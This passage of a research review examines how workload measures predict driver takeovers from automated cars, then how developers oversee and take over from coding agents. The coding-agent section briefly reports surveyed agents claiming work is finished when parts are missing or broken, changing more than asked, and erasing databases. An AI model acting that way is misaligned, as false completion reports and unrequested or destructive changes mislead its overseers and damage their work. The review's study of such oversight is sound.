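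Takeover performance has two parts, time and quality. Quality is how well the driver controls the car after taking over, which researchers judge from hard braking, swerving, the distance left to the hazard and similar measures. A longer takeover time isn't always worse. According to earlier meta-analyses cited in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), each extra second of warning lengthens takeover time by 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. A driver who gets seven seconds of warning instead of four therefore takes over 0.6 to 0.9 seconds later, but still has over two more seconds left to respond to the hazard.

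### Reading, texting and listening

Müller, Fernandes-Estrela and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of non-driving related tasks on mental workload and take-over times*, compared five activities during simulated Level 3 driving in town. Each of the 56 drivers read, listened to a podcast, watched a science programme, texted with the experimenter and monitored the drive, in varying order. During each activity, the researchers recorded the driver's heart activity for seven minutes, collected a NASA-TLX workload rating and ran a detection-response task with a small light near the left eye. The driver then received a takeover request in a separate stretch of the same drive and had six seconds to avoid an obstacle.

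| Activity | NASA-TLX (0–100) | Detection-response time | Takeover time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | 52 | 455 ms | 1.64 s |
| Listening | 51 | 347 ms | 1.10 s |
| Watching a video | 49 | 362 ms | 1.48 s |
| Texting | 46 | 537 ms | 1.49 s |
| Monitoring | 42 | 336 ms | 1.11 s |

The activity affected takeover time. Drivers took about half a second longer after reading than after monitoring. But the workload ratings predicted poorly which activities caused delay. Drivers rated listening almost as demanding as reading, yet they took over as quickly after listening as after monitoring. Texting had the second-lowest rating and the slowest button presses. Müller and colleagues suggest that people enjoyed texting and so underrated its workload.

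The three activities with slow takeovers all took the driver's eyes off the road. This agrees with the research reviewed in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving*, in which visual side tasks lengthened takeover time and auditory ones made little difference. Texting also keeps the hands busy, which could delay a button press even if the driver has spare mental capacity.

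Across all the activities, slower button presses went with slower takeovers and accounted for 10% of the variation in takeover time. The researchers measured the two in different parts of the drive, so the result tests whether one predicts the other. However, the reported effect size for the activity itself corresponds to about 26% of the variation. A camera that recognised a book or a phone might therefore predict takeover time better than a direct test of spare capacity. Some of the 10% probably comes from differences between activities, rather than between people doing the same activity.

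The slowest takeovers may matter more for safety than the average, but the printed results don't give a reliable figure for them. The reported time for the slowest tenth of takeovers after texting is more than 3.42 seconds. This is impossible if the average was 1.49 seconds and the standard deviation 0.28, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

Liu and colleagues report the longest delays after drivers had read news and summarised it aloud, which was true on the motorway, but in town the delay was longest after watching videos. The comparisons between activities used only 12 or 13 of the 18 drivers. The difference between news and video was only 0.09 standard deviations. The difference between news and music was 0.50, but with 12 drivers that would not reach statistical significance either. The news task also combined reading, thinking and speaking, so the experiment can't show which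 of them caused the delay.

### Workload, trust and the direction of the arrows

Side tasks that leave the eyes free are a better test of mental load. In *Exploring How Physio-Psychological States Affect Drivers’ Takeover Performance in Conditional Automated Vehicles*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 42 drivers each take over 21 times in a Level 3 simulator, with a ten-second time budget. Before each request, the drivers repeated items from a spoken series, counted backwards from 3,000, worked out directions from a spoken route or did nothing extra. They then had to leave the motorway, get around an accident or slow down for fog.

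The researchers analysed 812 takeovers with a structural equation model, which is a set of regression equations estimated together. Some of its variables are not measured directly. "Workload", for example, was whatever the ratings of mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration had in common. The researchers draw arrows between the variables beforehand, and the model estimates how strong each relationship is. In this model, the main arrows leading to takeover performance were:

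| Arrow | Strength |
| --- | --- |
| Workload to takeover time | 0.20 |
| Trust in the automation to takeover time | 0.14 |
| Trust in the automation to takeover quality | 0.08 |

A strength of 0.20 means that when rated workload was one standard deviation higher, takeover time was 0.20 standard deviations longer. Neither workload nor takeover time was significantly related to takeover quality. A monitor that predicted takeover time perfectly might therefore be of little use for predicting how well the driver would handle the car.

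The measure of quality is questionable, though. It counted hard braking, strong acceleration along the road and large deviations from the lane centre as poor performance. But drivers had to slow down when entering fog, and to below 60 km/h when leaving the motorway. Drivers who trusted the automation more may have scored higher simply because they braked more gently, which isn't necessarily safer.

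Heart, breathing, skin and eye signals from the two minutes before the request had no significant direct link to performance, only indirect links through workload or trust. The strength of an indirect link is the product of the arrows along it. For heart signals, it was:

−0.10 (heart to workload) × 0.20 (workload to takeover time) = −0.02

A change of one standard deviation in the heart signal therefore corresponded to a change of only 0.02 standard deviations in takeover time. Even if the model's assumed causal directions are right, a relationship that weak would be almost useless to a monitor.

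A structural equation model can't establish the direction of causation, because a model with some of its arrows reversed can often fit the data equally well. Wang and colleagues also collected the ratings after each takeover. They told drivers to rate only the period before it, but a driver who had just reacted late may have remembered that period as more demanding. The researchers describe all the fit indices as acceptable, but the comparative fit index was 0.931, below their own minimum of 0.95.

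The experiment is better evidence about cause than the model. Every driver did every side task, in a balanced order, so differences in average takeover time between the tasks are probably effects of the tasks. *Impact of Multi-Dimensional Cognitive Demands on Takeover Performance, Physiological and Eye-tracking Measures* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) appears to analyse the same experiment. Drivers took longer to respond after any of the three kinds of task than after none, even at the same level of rated workload, so the ratings must have missed something about the tasks that slowed drivers down.

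Takeover time also rose more steeply with rated workload for counting backwards than for the memory task, by 0.07 seconds per point on a scale from 1 to 21. The researchers describe this as a delay of 0.07 seconds, but if it is a difference in slope, the gap between the two tasks would grow by 0.7 seconds for every ten-point rise in the rating. A monitor that used one workload score for every kind of thinking would not account for this difference.

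After taking over, drivers who had reported more workload drove more slowly, by 0.21 metres per second for each point on the scale. Their steering angle and lane position did not change significantly. The researchers interpret the lower speed as caution. If so, the drivers were compensating for the load, and their slower speed wasn't a sign of poor driving.

### A pedestrian, a crashed car and two side tasks

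The situation on the road may affect the takeover much more than what the driver was doing beforehand. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues tested 38 drivers in a simulator at Villanova University. A recorded voice asked them to take over when a pedestrian walked into the road and stopped, or when a crashed or stopped vehicle blocked the left lane. Before the request, drivers either had no side task, held a conversation or did a spoken memory task like the one Goodridge and colleagues used. Each driver completed all six combinations of road event and task condition, and filled in the NASA-TLX after each.

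The drivers also wore a wristband and a forehead sensor for functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS). This method shines near-infrared light through the skin and skull and measures how much comes back. Blood with and without oxygen absorbs the light differently, so researchers can estimate changes in both by using more than one wavelength. Active brain tissue normally receives extra oxygenated blood, so a rise in oxygenated blood is a possible sign of mental work. Detectors 25 mm from the light source pick up light that has reached the outer brain. The researchers subtract the signal from detectors 10 mm from the source, which mostly reflects changes in the scalp.

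The first column of numbers in the table gives the result for a pedestrian and no side task, and the other columns show changes from that result. The two side-task columns also refer to the pedestrian. The p-values mark the significant changes.

| Measure | Pedestrian, no side task | Crashed vehicle instead | With conversation | With memory task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time from first action to clearing the hazard | 15.1 s | −6.5 s (p < 0.001) | −0.4 s | +0.1 s |
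| Separate braking events | 1.1 | −0.5 (p < 0.001) | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Mental demand rating | 3.9 | +0.3 | −0.7 | −1.3 (p = 0.012) |
| Effort rating | 3.5 | +0.1 | −0.8 (p = 0.047) | −1.3 (p = 0.001) |
| Number of skin responses | 4.9 | +0.7 | −1.9 (p = 0.032) | −2.9 (p = 0.001) |
| Skin responses per minute | 3.3 | +0.7 | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| Oxygenated blood signal | 0.18 | +0.02 | −0.25 (p = 0.004) | −0.06 |

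The side tasks changed the ratings but not the length of the manoeuvre. The type of hazard made a large difference to the manoeuvre but not to the ratings, and Azimi and colleagues conclude that the hazard context is the main influence on how people take over.

This is true of what they measured, but their choice of measure made that result more likely. The interval starts with the driver's first action, so it leaves out takeover time, which a side task seems most likely to delay. It ends when the driver stops, changes lane or passes the hazard, and a pedestrian standing in the road may take longer to deal with than a blocked lane. Drivers also always met the pedestrian before the crashed vehicle, so practice may explain some of the difference, as the researchers acknowledge.

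The lack of an effect from the side tasks is also uncertain. The 95% interval for the memory task runs from about 2.4 seconds shorter to 2.5 seconds longer, which is wide enough to include an effect that would matter on the road. Drivers with a side task did slow less in front of the crashed vehicle, by a total of about 12 metres per second compared with about 18 without one. This could mean that they braked more efficiently or were less careful.

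The lower ratings are surprising, because a memory task ought to increase workload. The researchers suggest that waiting for something to go wrong is itself demanding, and that a side task gave drivers something definite to focus on. They think the skin and brain signals support the idea that monitoring alone was more demanding, because these also fell during side tasks. Drivers may also have neglected the side task to watch the road.

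Drivers probably showed less skin activity with a side task because those recordings were shorter. They had fewer skin responses, but not significantly fewer per minute. Dividing the number of responses by the rate gives recordings of about 90 seconds without a task, 51 with conversation and 44 with the memory task. Shorter recordings would also explain the drop in total skin activity, which adds up the signal over time.

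The brain signals are not much clearer. Conversation significantly lowered the oxygenated blood signal only in the pedestrian condition, and the memory task did so only in the crash condition. A procedural error made nine drivers' recordings unusable, and the analysis treated up to 16 channels on the same forehead as largely separate evidence, which probably makes the p-values too small. The researchers also filtered out changes faster than 0.08 hertz, or one cycle every 12.5 seconds. This removes noise from breathing and the heartbeat but also blurs anything that happens within a seven-second time budget.

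Heart rate variability did not differ significantly between the conditions in the main analysis, but the wristband readings look unreliable. The average RMSSD was around 195 ms, whereas Müller and colleagues recorded 34 to 46 ms with an electrocardiogram. The software discarded a recording only if successive heartbeat intervals differed by more than 2.5 seconds, so a single missed beat would usually have stayed in the data.

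Azimi and colleagues expected bodily signals to be associated with slower or less stable takeovers, but they report no test of this. Their experiment compares average results across conditions, so it provides no evidence about whether a driver's ratings, skin responses or brain signals could have predicted how well that driver took over.

### Why load might not delay an emergency stop

Mental load slowed takeovers in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but it doesn't slow every reaction. Engström, Markkula and colleagues (2017) proposed the cognitive control hypothesis to explain why, in *Effects of cognitive load on driving performance*. According to this hypothesis, load harms the parts of driving that need deliberate control but not those that have become automatic. People need deliberate control for unfamiliar tasks and for signals that don't always call for the same response.

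Brake lights are such a signal, because drivers often see them without having to brake. Looming, when an object suddenly grows larger in the windscreen, almost always requires braking. A driver absorbed in a phone call should therefore respond late to brake lights but as quickly as an undistracted driver to looming.

The hypothesis can seem circular if "automatic" just means "unaffected by load". Engström, Markkula and colleagues (2018), in *Simulating the effect of cognitive load on braking responses*, reply that a response becomes automatic when people have repeatedly met a signal that calls for the same action each time. Researchers can in principle judge this before running the experiment.

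They used the hypothesis to explain why experiments disagree about how much load delays braking. Across ten conditions from six studies of drivers following a car that brakes, the delay depended on the gap between the cars, measured in seconds of travel:

delay caused by load (ms) = 437 × gap − 398

The delay is about 40 ms with a one-second gap but about 480 ms with a two-second gap. Drivers with capacity to spare can respond to the brake lights straight away, but loaded drivers have to wait for the looming, which starts later when the car ahead is farther away.

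Engström and colleagues turned this into a simulation in which the driver builds up evidence until it reaches a threshold and then brakes:

growth of evidence = looming × its weight + brake lights × their weight + deliberate control + noise

Looming has a large weight because drivers respond to it automatically. Brake lights have a small weight, and without looming they trigger braking only when combined with deliberate control. A demanding side task sets the deliberate control term to zero. The simulation reproduced the main pattern in the experiments, which shows that the mechanism could work. But the researchers had fitted it to the same results and had to estimate some of the gaps because the original papers didn't report them.

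*Effects of cognitive load on response time* (2018) reports a more direct test, in two experiments with the same mental task. The task slowed button presses in the detection-response task but did not delay braking when the car ahead braked unexpectedly. But in an earlier experiment, Engström, Ljung Aust and Viström found that drivers doing a memory task released the accelerator 178 ms later when the car ahead braked critically. The delay didn't depend significantly on how often drivers had met the situation. This fits poorly with the hypothesis, which predicts that load will delay drivers who expect the braking more than it delays drivers taken by surprise, because those who expect it can prepare deliberately.

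On this account, load should impair responses to most takeover requests. A tone with a ten-second time budget comes before anything looms, and few drivers have practised responding to it. Wang and colleagues found that takeover time rose with rated workload, which fits this account well. In Müller and colleagues' experiment, drivers rated a podcast as demanding but took over quickly, which seems not to fit. However, the podcast didn't significantly slow their button presses either, so it may have taken less capacity than the ratings suggest. The delays after reading and texting are weak evidence either way, because the hypothesis concerns mental load when the eyes are free.

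Azimi and colleagues' results are a weak test of the hypothesis, which is mostly about how soon people respond, because the interval they measured begins after the response. Choosing a way around a pedestrian seems to need deliberate control, so load should have made that manoeuvre worse. But drivers could have abandoned the side task when they heard the request, which would have removed the load before they had to choose. An experiment could settle the matter by keeping the memory task going during the takeover and comparing responses to a tone on an empty road with responses to an object that suddenly looms ahead.

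If the hypothesis is right, the detection-response task is better suited to some takeovers than others. Pressing a button when a tone or light comes on is unfamiliar, like responding to a takeover request. Slow presses may therefore indicate that a driver will respond late to a request, but they may exaggerate the danger in an emergency where the driver only has to brake.

### Asking drivers how much capacity they have left

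Perceived spare capacity, or rated capability minus rated demand, may also predict takeover performance. *Examining the Role of Driver Perception in Takeover Time* (2024), from researchers at Delft, reports that drivers generally took longer to take over when their perceived spare capacity was lower. In *Predicting drivers takeover time* (2025), adding 13 other driver characteristics to a machine-learning model that already used this score did not significantly improve its predictions.

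That makes the score attractive, since a car maker would rather collect two ratings than 13 facts about each driver. But the relationship does not hold where spare capacity is highest. In the 2024 analysis, drivers who thought the task was easy and themselves highly capable took considerably longer to regain control. They may have been too relaxed or seen that there was no hurry. A monitor that treated high spare capacity as readiness would predict that these drivers would be among the fastest.

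The timing of the ratings is also a problem. In the Delft experiment with nine takeovers per driver, drivers gave these ratings right after each takeover, when they already knew how it had gone. If the prediction models used ratings collected the same way, some of their accuracy may come from drivers describing a slow takeover that had already happened. The score needs testing with ratings that drivers give before the takeover request.

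A car could prompt the driver for such a rating two minutes before a planned takeover, for example at a motorway exit. To get a rating before an unexpected takeover, it would have to interrupt the driver repeatedly. Even before a planned takeover, drivers would have to guess how demanding the road will be, and someone absorbed in a film may not guess well.

### What a readiness monitor could justify

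The button presses in Müller and colleagues' experiment are among the better predictors here, but a monitor relying on them would still be far from able to judge individual drivers. They account for 10% of the variation, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.32. Suppose a monitor with that accuracy flagged the tenth of drivers predicted to be slowest. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 23% of the flagged drivers would be among the actual slowest tenth, compared with 10% if drivers were flagged at random. The monitor would also miss about 77% of the slowest drivers. Bodily signals may do worse, since the links in Wang and colleagues' model were weak and Goodridge and colleagues found no relationship between pupil response and takeover time.

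That is good enough for an action that does little harm when the monitor is wrong. For example, a car could give an earlier or more noticeable takeover request to a driver who is reading, because reading delayed takeovers by half a second on average. The camera would only have to recognise where the driver is looking, not estimate workload. A workload measure might help with a driver who is looking at the road but lost in thought, and the same precaution would be reasonable then.

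A low workload reading does not justify giving the driver less time to take over. The driver could be drowsy, the reading could be wrong, and a quick first action doesn't guarantee good control afterwards. For the same reasons, a car shouldn't use such a reading to decide that the driver is fit to do so, and investigators shouldn't use it after a crash as proof that the driver was ready.

A monitor that measures only the driver also misses the demands of the situation, such as dense traffic or a pedestrian in the road, which the car's own sensors can often detect. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, divides the influences on takeover time into these demands and the driver's capability. Azimi and colleagues suggest earlier or more urgent takeover requests when the hazard is a moving pedestrian, which is sensible even though their experiment may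 exaggerate the difference between hazards.

Before a car maker relies on a workload monitor, it should compare the monitor with a simple rule based only on what the driver is doing and what is on the road ahead. The comparison should include only drivers whose data weren't used to develop either one, and cover both how quickly they take over and how well they control the car. If heart, skin or pupil signals don't improve on the rule's predictions, the car maker has little reason to record them.

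## Developers who supervise coding agents

Software developers who use a coding agent are also responsible for monitoring an automated system, and they sometimes take over from it. A coding agent is an AI system that plans a programming task, edits files and runs commands by itself, while the developer approves, stops or corrects what it does. Developers usually rate their workload as much lower with an agent. But they tend to rate the whole task at once, so it's unclear from the score whether the agent saved them work or they did less checking.

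### What the overseer does

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at the same company as the researchers. They found four forms of oversight work. Developers set limits before the agent starts, for example by listing things it must never delete (a priori control). They agree on a plan with the agent and split the job into small pieces (co-planning). While the agent runs, they may read its log or written reasoning and stop it if necessary (real-time monitoring). Afterwards, they check and correct the result (post hoc review).

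For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 developers use agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes, then had them draw diagrams of how they supervise. The paper's seven stages separate some activities that the four forms combine. The last column of the table sorts the activities into monitoring and intervention.

| Activity | Dhanorkar and colleagues | Park and colleagues | Type of task |
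| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Setting limits and standing instructions | A priori control | Plan, Update Assets | Preparation |
| Agreeing a plan | Co-planning | Plan | Preparation |
| Watching the agent run | Real-time monitoring | Monitor | Monitoring |
| Doing something else while it runs | No separate form | Wait | Neither |
| Approving or refusing a step | No separate form | No separate stage | Monitoring, or intervention if the developer refuses |
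| Checking the result | Post hoc review | Review | Monitoring |
| Telling the agent what to correct | Post hoc review | Teach | Intervention |
| Repairing the code by hand | Post hoc review | Manual Fix | Intervention |

Checking the result counts as monitoring here because its purpose is to notice what needs correction, although the agent has already stopped.

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched an agent while it worked. They gave it small tasks, which it finished quickly, and relied on checking the result. Some noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One developer in the study by Park and colleagues sometimes watched YouTube while the agent worked.

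Like a Level 3 driver, these developers could look away, but they had to notice problems themselves, as a Level 2 driver does, because they couldn't count on a signal when something went wrong. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, and 41% said that agents often reported work as finished when parts of it were missing or broken.

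In the survey, 65% of developers stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% named a risky or destructive command as a reason.

Correcting an agent can take several rounds. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that redirecting an agent during a run didn't work, so the only option was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Intervening can also create more monitoring, since other developers felt they had to check all the code again after every fix in case the agent had changed something elsewhere.

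Developers repaired code by hand when the change was simple, or when they expected that giving the agent more instructions would be inefficient. Manual repairs therefore include some very easy jobs and probably some of the hardest, so an average workload rating wouldn't represent either kind. Developers also seem to discuss manual repair relatively little. Park and colleagues sorted 1,114 excerpts from 30 Reddit discussions by stage and found 366 about review, 73 about watching the agent run and 40 about manual repair. These counts don't show how developers spend their time, because people may write most about what annoys them.

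### Lower ratings with an agent

*From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026) compared two modes of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that developers could consult and an agent, in an experiment with 24 developers who had to find their way around existing software. With the agent, the average task time was 61.7% lower and the NASA-TLX score was 57.4% lower, but the code was not significantly more correct. Developers also moved from active collaboration to passive supervision, which Appelt and Glauben see as a risk to the developers' skills.

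The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the tasks also became shorter. If developers rated their average workload, the accumulated workload fell even more than the score:

0.426 × 0.383 = 0.163, or 84% less

If they rated the accumulated workload instead, the average workload per minute went up slightly:

0.426 ÷ 0.383 = 1.11, or 11% more

So the same result could mean that each minute with the agent was less than half as demanding, or a little more demanding. Both calculations assume that a score of zero means no workload, which is doubtful because people who only wait still give scores above zero.

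In an earlier experiment, *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), 20 students solved programming problems with GitHub Copilot, which they used regularly, and with OpenHands, an agent that was new to them. They solved 60% of the tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot. When asked to compare the two afterwards, they reported significantly less cognitive load with the agent. The agent ran on a model from early 2025, so the success rates are out of date, but the method of measuring effort is still worth examining.

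Among people who solved their task, Chen and colleagues report 12.5 minutes of user effort with the agent and 25.1 with Copilot. They counted only the time between the agent's actions, when the user was reading the output or writing a new instruction. The agent worked for another 15.4 minutes, bringing the total to 27.9. They counted this time as no effort, whether the user monitored every step in real time or, as one participant put it, was "just kind of sitting there".

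The students also seem to have understood the agent's work less well. Of the 20, 55% said they understood Copilot's output better, though the overall preference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). This is weak evidence by itself, but the interviews are consistent with it. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that even changing a font size took quite some time because the agent had written the code.

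### Less work or less checking

A low workload score after using an agent could mean that the agent did most of the work, that the developer did little checking, or both. Suppose two developers each wait 30 minutes for an agent, with a workload of 10 on the 0–100 scale. One gets clear code and checks it carefully for ten minutes, with a workload of 20. The other gets confusing code, struggles with it for two minutes at a workload of 40 and then accepts it. If both report their average, the scores are:

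careful check: (30 × 10 + 10 × 20) ÷ 40 = 12.5

abandoned check: (30 × 10 + 2 × 40) ÷ 32 = 11.9

On a questionnaire that moves in steps of five, these are the same answer.

There is good evidence that agents save work. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, students spent a lot of time setting up their software when they used Copilot, but the agent did the setup for them. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said that agents reduced their workload.

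But many developers also check less than they might. Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a destructive command or reading a secret file, without looking at it closely. This share was only slightly lower among developers who reviewed code carefully (61%) than among the rest (67%). Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents involving agents approved actions this way more often than those who didn't.

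A developer who approves a step without reading it closely may still be monitoring the agent. Wu and colleagues cite usage records from Claude Code, a coding agent, in which experienced users let the agent act without approval more often but also interrupted it more often. These users may have moved their attention from individual requests to the run as a whole. Some requests are also harmless enough to approve at a glance.

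The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed used several shortcuts when reviewing finished code, such as checking the agent's plan and assuming the agent had followed it, or treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct. These shortcuts save effort and often work, so a lower workload rating can reflect efficient reviewing. They fail when the agent departs from the plan or the tests miss an error. In a survey of 21 experienced users reported in *Hedwig* (2026), the most common worry, named by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review.

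Supervising agents can be hard work even when the total workload is low. Wu and colleagues asked developers about ten supervision activities, and 63% rated at least five of them as very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents both gave such ratings and said that agents had reduced their workload. Both answers can be true if agents remove many hours of easy work but leave short periods of difficult work. The survey didn't ask how demanding the same developers find writing code by hand, so the ratings can't show that supervision is harder than coding.

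More careful checking may raise the workload score. In an eye-tracking experiment by Tang and colleagues (2024), cited in the study of biometrics described below, developers who knew that AI had written some code performed better and had a higher workload. A lower workload rating would not be an improvement if a tool achieved it by making developers forget where the code came from.

The correctness of the final code doesn't show whether a developer was checking, because it also depends on the agent. Suppose one agent gets 10% of its tasks wrong and the developer catches and fixes half of these failures. Another agent gets 5% wrong and the developer catches none. In both cases 95% of the finished work is correct. For the same reason, although Appelt and Glauben's experiment found no significant gain in correctness, this doesn't show that developers checked less. In *How Developers Use AI Agents*,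 Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) observed 19 developers working on 33 real software issues with an agent. Those who worked actively with it succeeded more often, which is some evidence that active involvement helps. But better developers may also be more active, so the involvement may not have caused the success.

### Brain activity and skin conductance

Bodily signals might reveal effort that ratings miss. In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026) recorded bodily signals from 60 students in Italy and Denmark during two 20-minute programming tasks, one with ChatGPT and one without. ChatGPT answered questions in a chat window but did not carry out the task as an agent would, so the experiment did not study supervision.

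The main EEG measure was theta power divided by alpha power, which should rise with workload. The ratio was lower for students who had ChatGPT on the first task (p = 0.02), but there was no clear difference on the second (p = 0.79).

Burelli and colleagues report that the ratio was also lower in the full sample, but their main estimate, −1.11, refers only to the first task because their full model allows the effect of AI to differ between tasks. Adding the estimated change for the second task gives −1.11 + 1.27 = 0.16, almost the same as the 0.15 they found when they analysed that task alone. The EEG evidence for a lower workload therefore comes from only one of the two tasks.

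On the second task, students with ChatGPT blinked more. The researchers also interpret this as lower workload, because people blink less when they concentrate on a screen. Skin conductance and heart rate variability did not differ significantly with and without AI on either task. Only the 34 students in Italy wore the sensors for these signals, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

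Even taken at face value, a lower EEG ratio could mean either less work or less checking. Burelli and colleagues interpret it as lower engagement because the AI does part of the creative work, but a student who pasted in ChatGPT's answer without reading it would presumably show lower engagement too. The effect was also small. AI use and task order together accounted for about 2% of the variation in the ratio.

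Students with larger brief skin conductance responses early in the task tended to produce less correct code when working without ChatGPT, but not when working with it. A workload monitor developed on programming without AI might therefore fail when the same people use AI. Ratings of mental demand had no significant relationship with correctness, with or without ChatGPT.

*The Vibe Paradox* (2026), from Oregon State University, compares coding agents with AI that doesn't act by itself. EEG recordings indicated higher cognitive load with the agent, the opposite of what the ratings suggest. Participants asked how the code worked and read it when they used the other AI, but with the agent they described what the app should do and tried out the running app. Trying out the app can quickly reveal a broken button, but it won't reveal a password stored in the code.

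| Study | Comparison | Workload measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appelt and Glauben | Agent with assistant | NASA-TLX | 57.4% lower with the agent |
| Chen and colleagues | Agent with assistant | One question at the end | Lower with the agent |
| Wu and colleagues | None | Survey answers | 83% report less workload |
| Burelli and colleagues | Chatbot with no AI | EEG | Lower with AI on the first task only |
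| Burelli and colleagues | Chatbot with no AI | Skin conductance, heart rate variability | No significant difference |
| *The Vibe Paradox* | Agent with other AI | EEG | Higher with the agent |

The higher EEG load and lower ratings among developers using agents resemble the dissociation among Tesla owners in busy traffic, who rated automated driving as easier but reacted more slowly. But the developers' ratings and EEG recordings come from different people doing different tasks. To establish a dissociation, researchers would have to collect both from the same people on the same task and rule out fatigue, which can also raise theta power.

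### Errors, questions and separate ratings

Researchers could find out what a low workload rating means by also measuring how well developers check and repair the agent's work. The most direct method is to plant known errors in the work and count how many the developer catches. The automated tests should miss these errors, or the count will mostly reflect the quality of the tests. Researchers also need to count how often developers reject correct code, because someone who rejects everything would catch every error.

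Researchers can also ask developers which files the agent changed, why it chose a particular method and what it left undone. This tests situation awareness, but people who expect questions will pay more attention than usual. It would be safer to ask only once, without warning, after the developer has approved the work.

Separate ratings for watching, checking and repairing would show which activity is demanding. *ParallelPilot* (2026) reports an experiment with 16 developers on a tool for supervising several agents. The experiment had separate hypotheses about the effort of monitoring and the effectiveness of interventions. But an effective intervention can still be exhausting, so researchers should also ask how much effort it takes.

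*AgentStepper* (2026) comes closer to measuring workload during a repair. Its participants had to understand and debug software agents, and they filled in the NASA-TLX after each of three tasks. Those who had a special debugging tool gave lower workload ratings in all three. Participants were diagnosing faults in the agent itself rather than finishing its incomplete work, but the same procedure would suit a developer who takes over the agent's code.

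Together, these measures could distinguish two explanations for a low rating:

| Measure | If the agent saved work | If the developer checked less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating of the whole task | Low | Low |
| Planted errors caught | About as many as before | Fewer |
| Questions about what the agent did | Mostly correct answers | Many wrong answers |
| Rating of a later repair | Moderate | High |

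Results are likely to be mixed, since a developer can save time on typing and also skip some checks. The repair is especially informative because problems from earlier neglect may not appear until then. Burelli and colleagues cite an experiment by Sankaranarayanan (2026) in which people with unrestricted AI built software as productively as people who used AI with structured support. When both groups later had to maintain the software without AI, 77% of the unrestricted group failed, compared with 39% of the supported group.

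### Taking over from an agent

No study appears to have measured a developer's workload at the moment of taking over from a coding agent. The experiments above compare whole tasks or types of AI, while the interviews and observations describe interventions without measuring workload. Takeovers from automated cars are the best-studied comparison, but only some of those findings apply to coding agents.

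Developers who supervise coding agents most resemble operators of other automated systems in the period before a takeover. Both have been doing something other than the task itself, may not have watched closely, and have to understand a situation that the automation helped to create. Their skills can also fade, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators. The finding that a low workload rating doesn't prove that an operator is ready to take over should apply to developers too.

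Taking over from a coding agent is very different from taking over from an automated car. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in a driving simulator, where pressing the brake ends the automation and gives the driver full control at once. A developer can often pause the agent, read for ten minutes, correct one function and hand the rest back. There is usually no time budget, and a fast first action may be a bad sign if the developer started editing before understanding the problem.

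Developers who have saved earlier versions of the code can also undo some mistakes by discarding an agent's changes, whereas a driver can't undo a collision. But Dhanorkar and colleagues mention agents that have erased databases, and nobody can make a leaked password secret again. For such actions, the comparison with driving is closer. The developer has time to think if the agent asks for permission, but otherwise has only until the damage is done to step in. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 19% of those who explained what would make them give agents more autonomy mentioned limiting or undoing the damage from mistakes.

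A repair can take hours. Unlike a driver, who can see the lorry ahead, a developer may have to spend much of that time working out which files the agent changed, what it was trying to do and which of its assumptions were wrong. Developers who waited or watched videos while the agent worked presumably have more to work out than those who followed it, but nobody seems to have measured how much more.

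*Handoff Debt* (2026) offers a way to measure the work of taking over from a coding agent, although in its experiments another AI agent takes over, not a developer. Handoff debt is the extra effort the second agent needs because the first passed on too little information. The researchers keep both agents, the unfinished code and the point of interruption the same, and vary only the information the second agent receives. They record how many actions it takes, how many tool results it receives and how much text it processes.

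A version for people could give developers the same unfinished code with either a good summary of the agent's work or no summary. The differences in repair time and rated workload would measure the time and effort needed to rebuild context. Comparing developers who had watched the agent with developers who had done something else would also show whether monitoring makes the takeover easier. Each developer should repair any given piece of code only once, since the second attempt would be much easier.

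Longer takeovers would make some measurements easier than in driving. A 30-minute repair is long enough for conventional recordings of heart rate variability and for a detection-response task with about 450 signals, one every four seconds. Pressing a response button would be difficult while typing, so a foot switch might work better. Researchers would also need to check that the signals don't disrupt the developer's train of thought.

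The start of a takeover is harder to identify in coding than in driving. In a car, it starts with an alert tone or the driver's own decision to act, and the first control action follows within seconds. A developer may suspect a mistake, read the code, ask the agent about it, give it another chance and only then begin to edit. Measuring workload only from the first edit could miss most of the work of understanding what went wrong. Researchers could instead record when the developer first notices a problem, stops relying on the agent and makes the first edit, and measure workload separately between these points.

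## People who watch several machines or AI agents at once

A person who can look away from one machine while it works can use the time to watch another. Their workload depends partly on how often two machines need help at once and how long it takes to remember what each was doing. Robotics researchers have studied this problem for more than 20 years. The evidence on AI agents so far is mostly surveys and arguments.

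### Moving lunar rocks while listening for alarms

In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 people in virtual-reality headsets used a robot arm to move rocks on a simulated Moon. In manual mode, they steered the arm with a joystick. In gaze-assisted mode, they looked at a rock or a place to put it and confirmed with a button, and the robot did the rest. They had to put the rocks either anywhere on a platform 30 cm wide or inside a 10 cm square.

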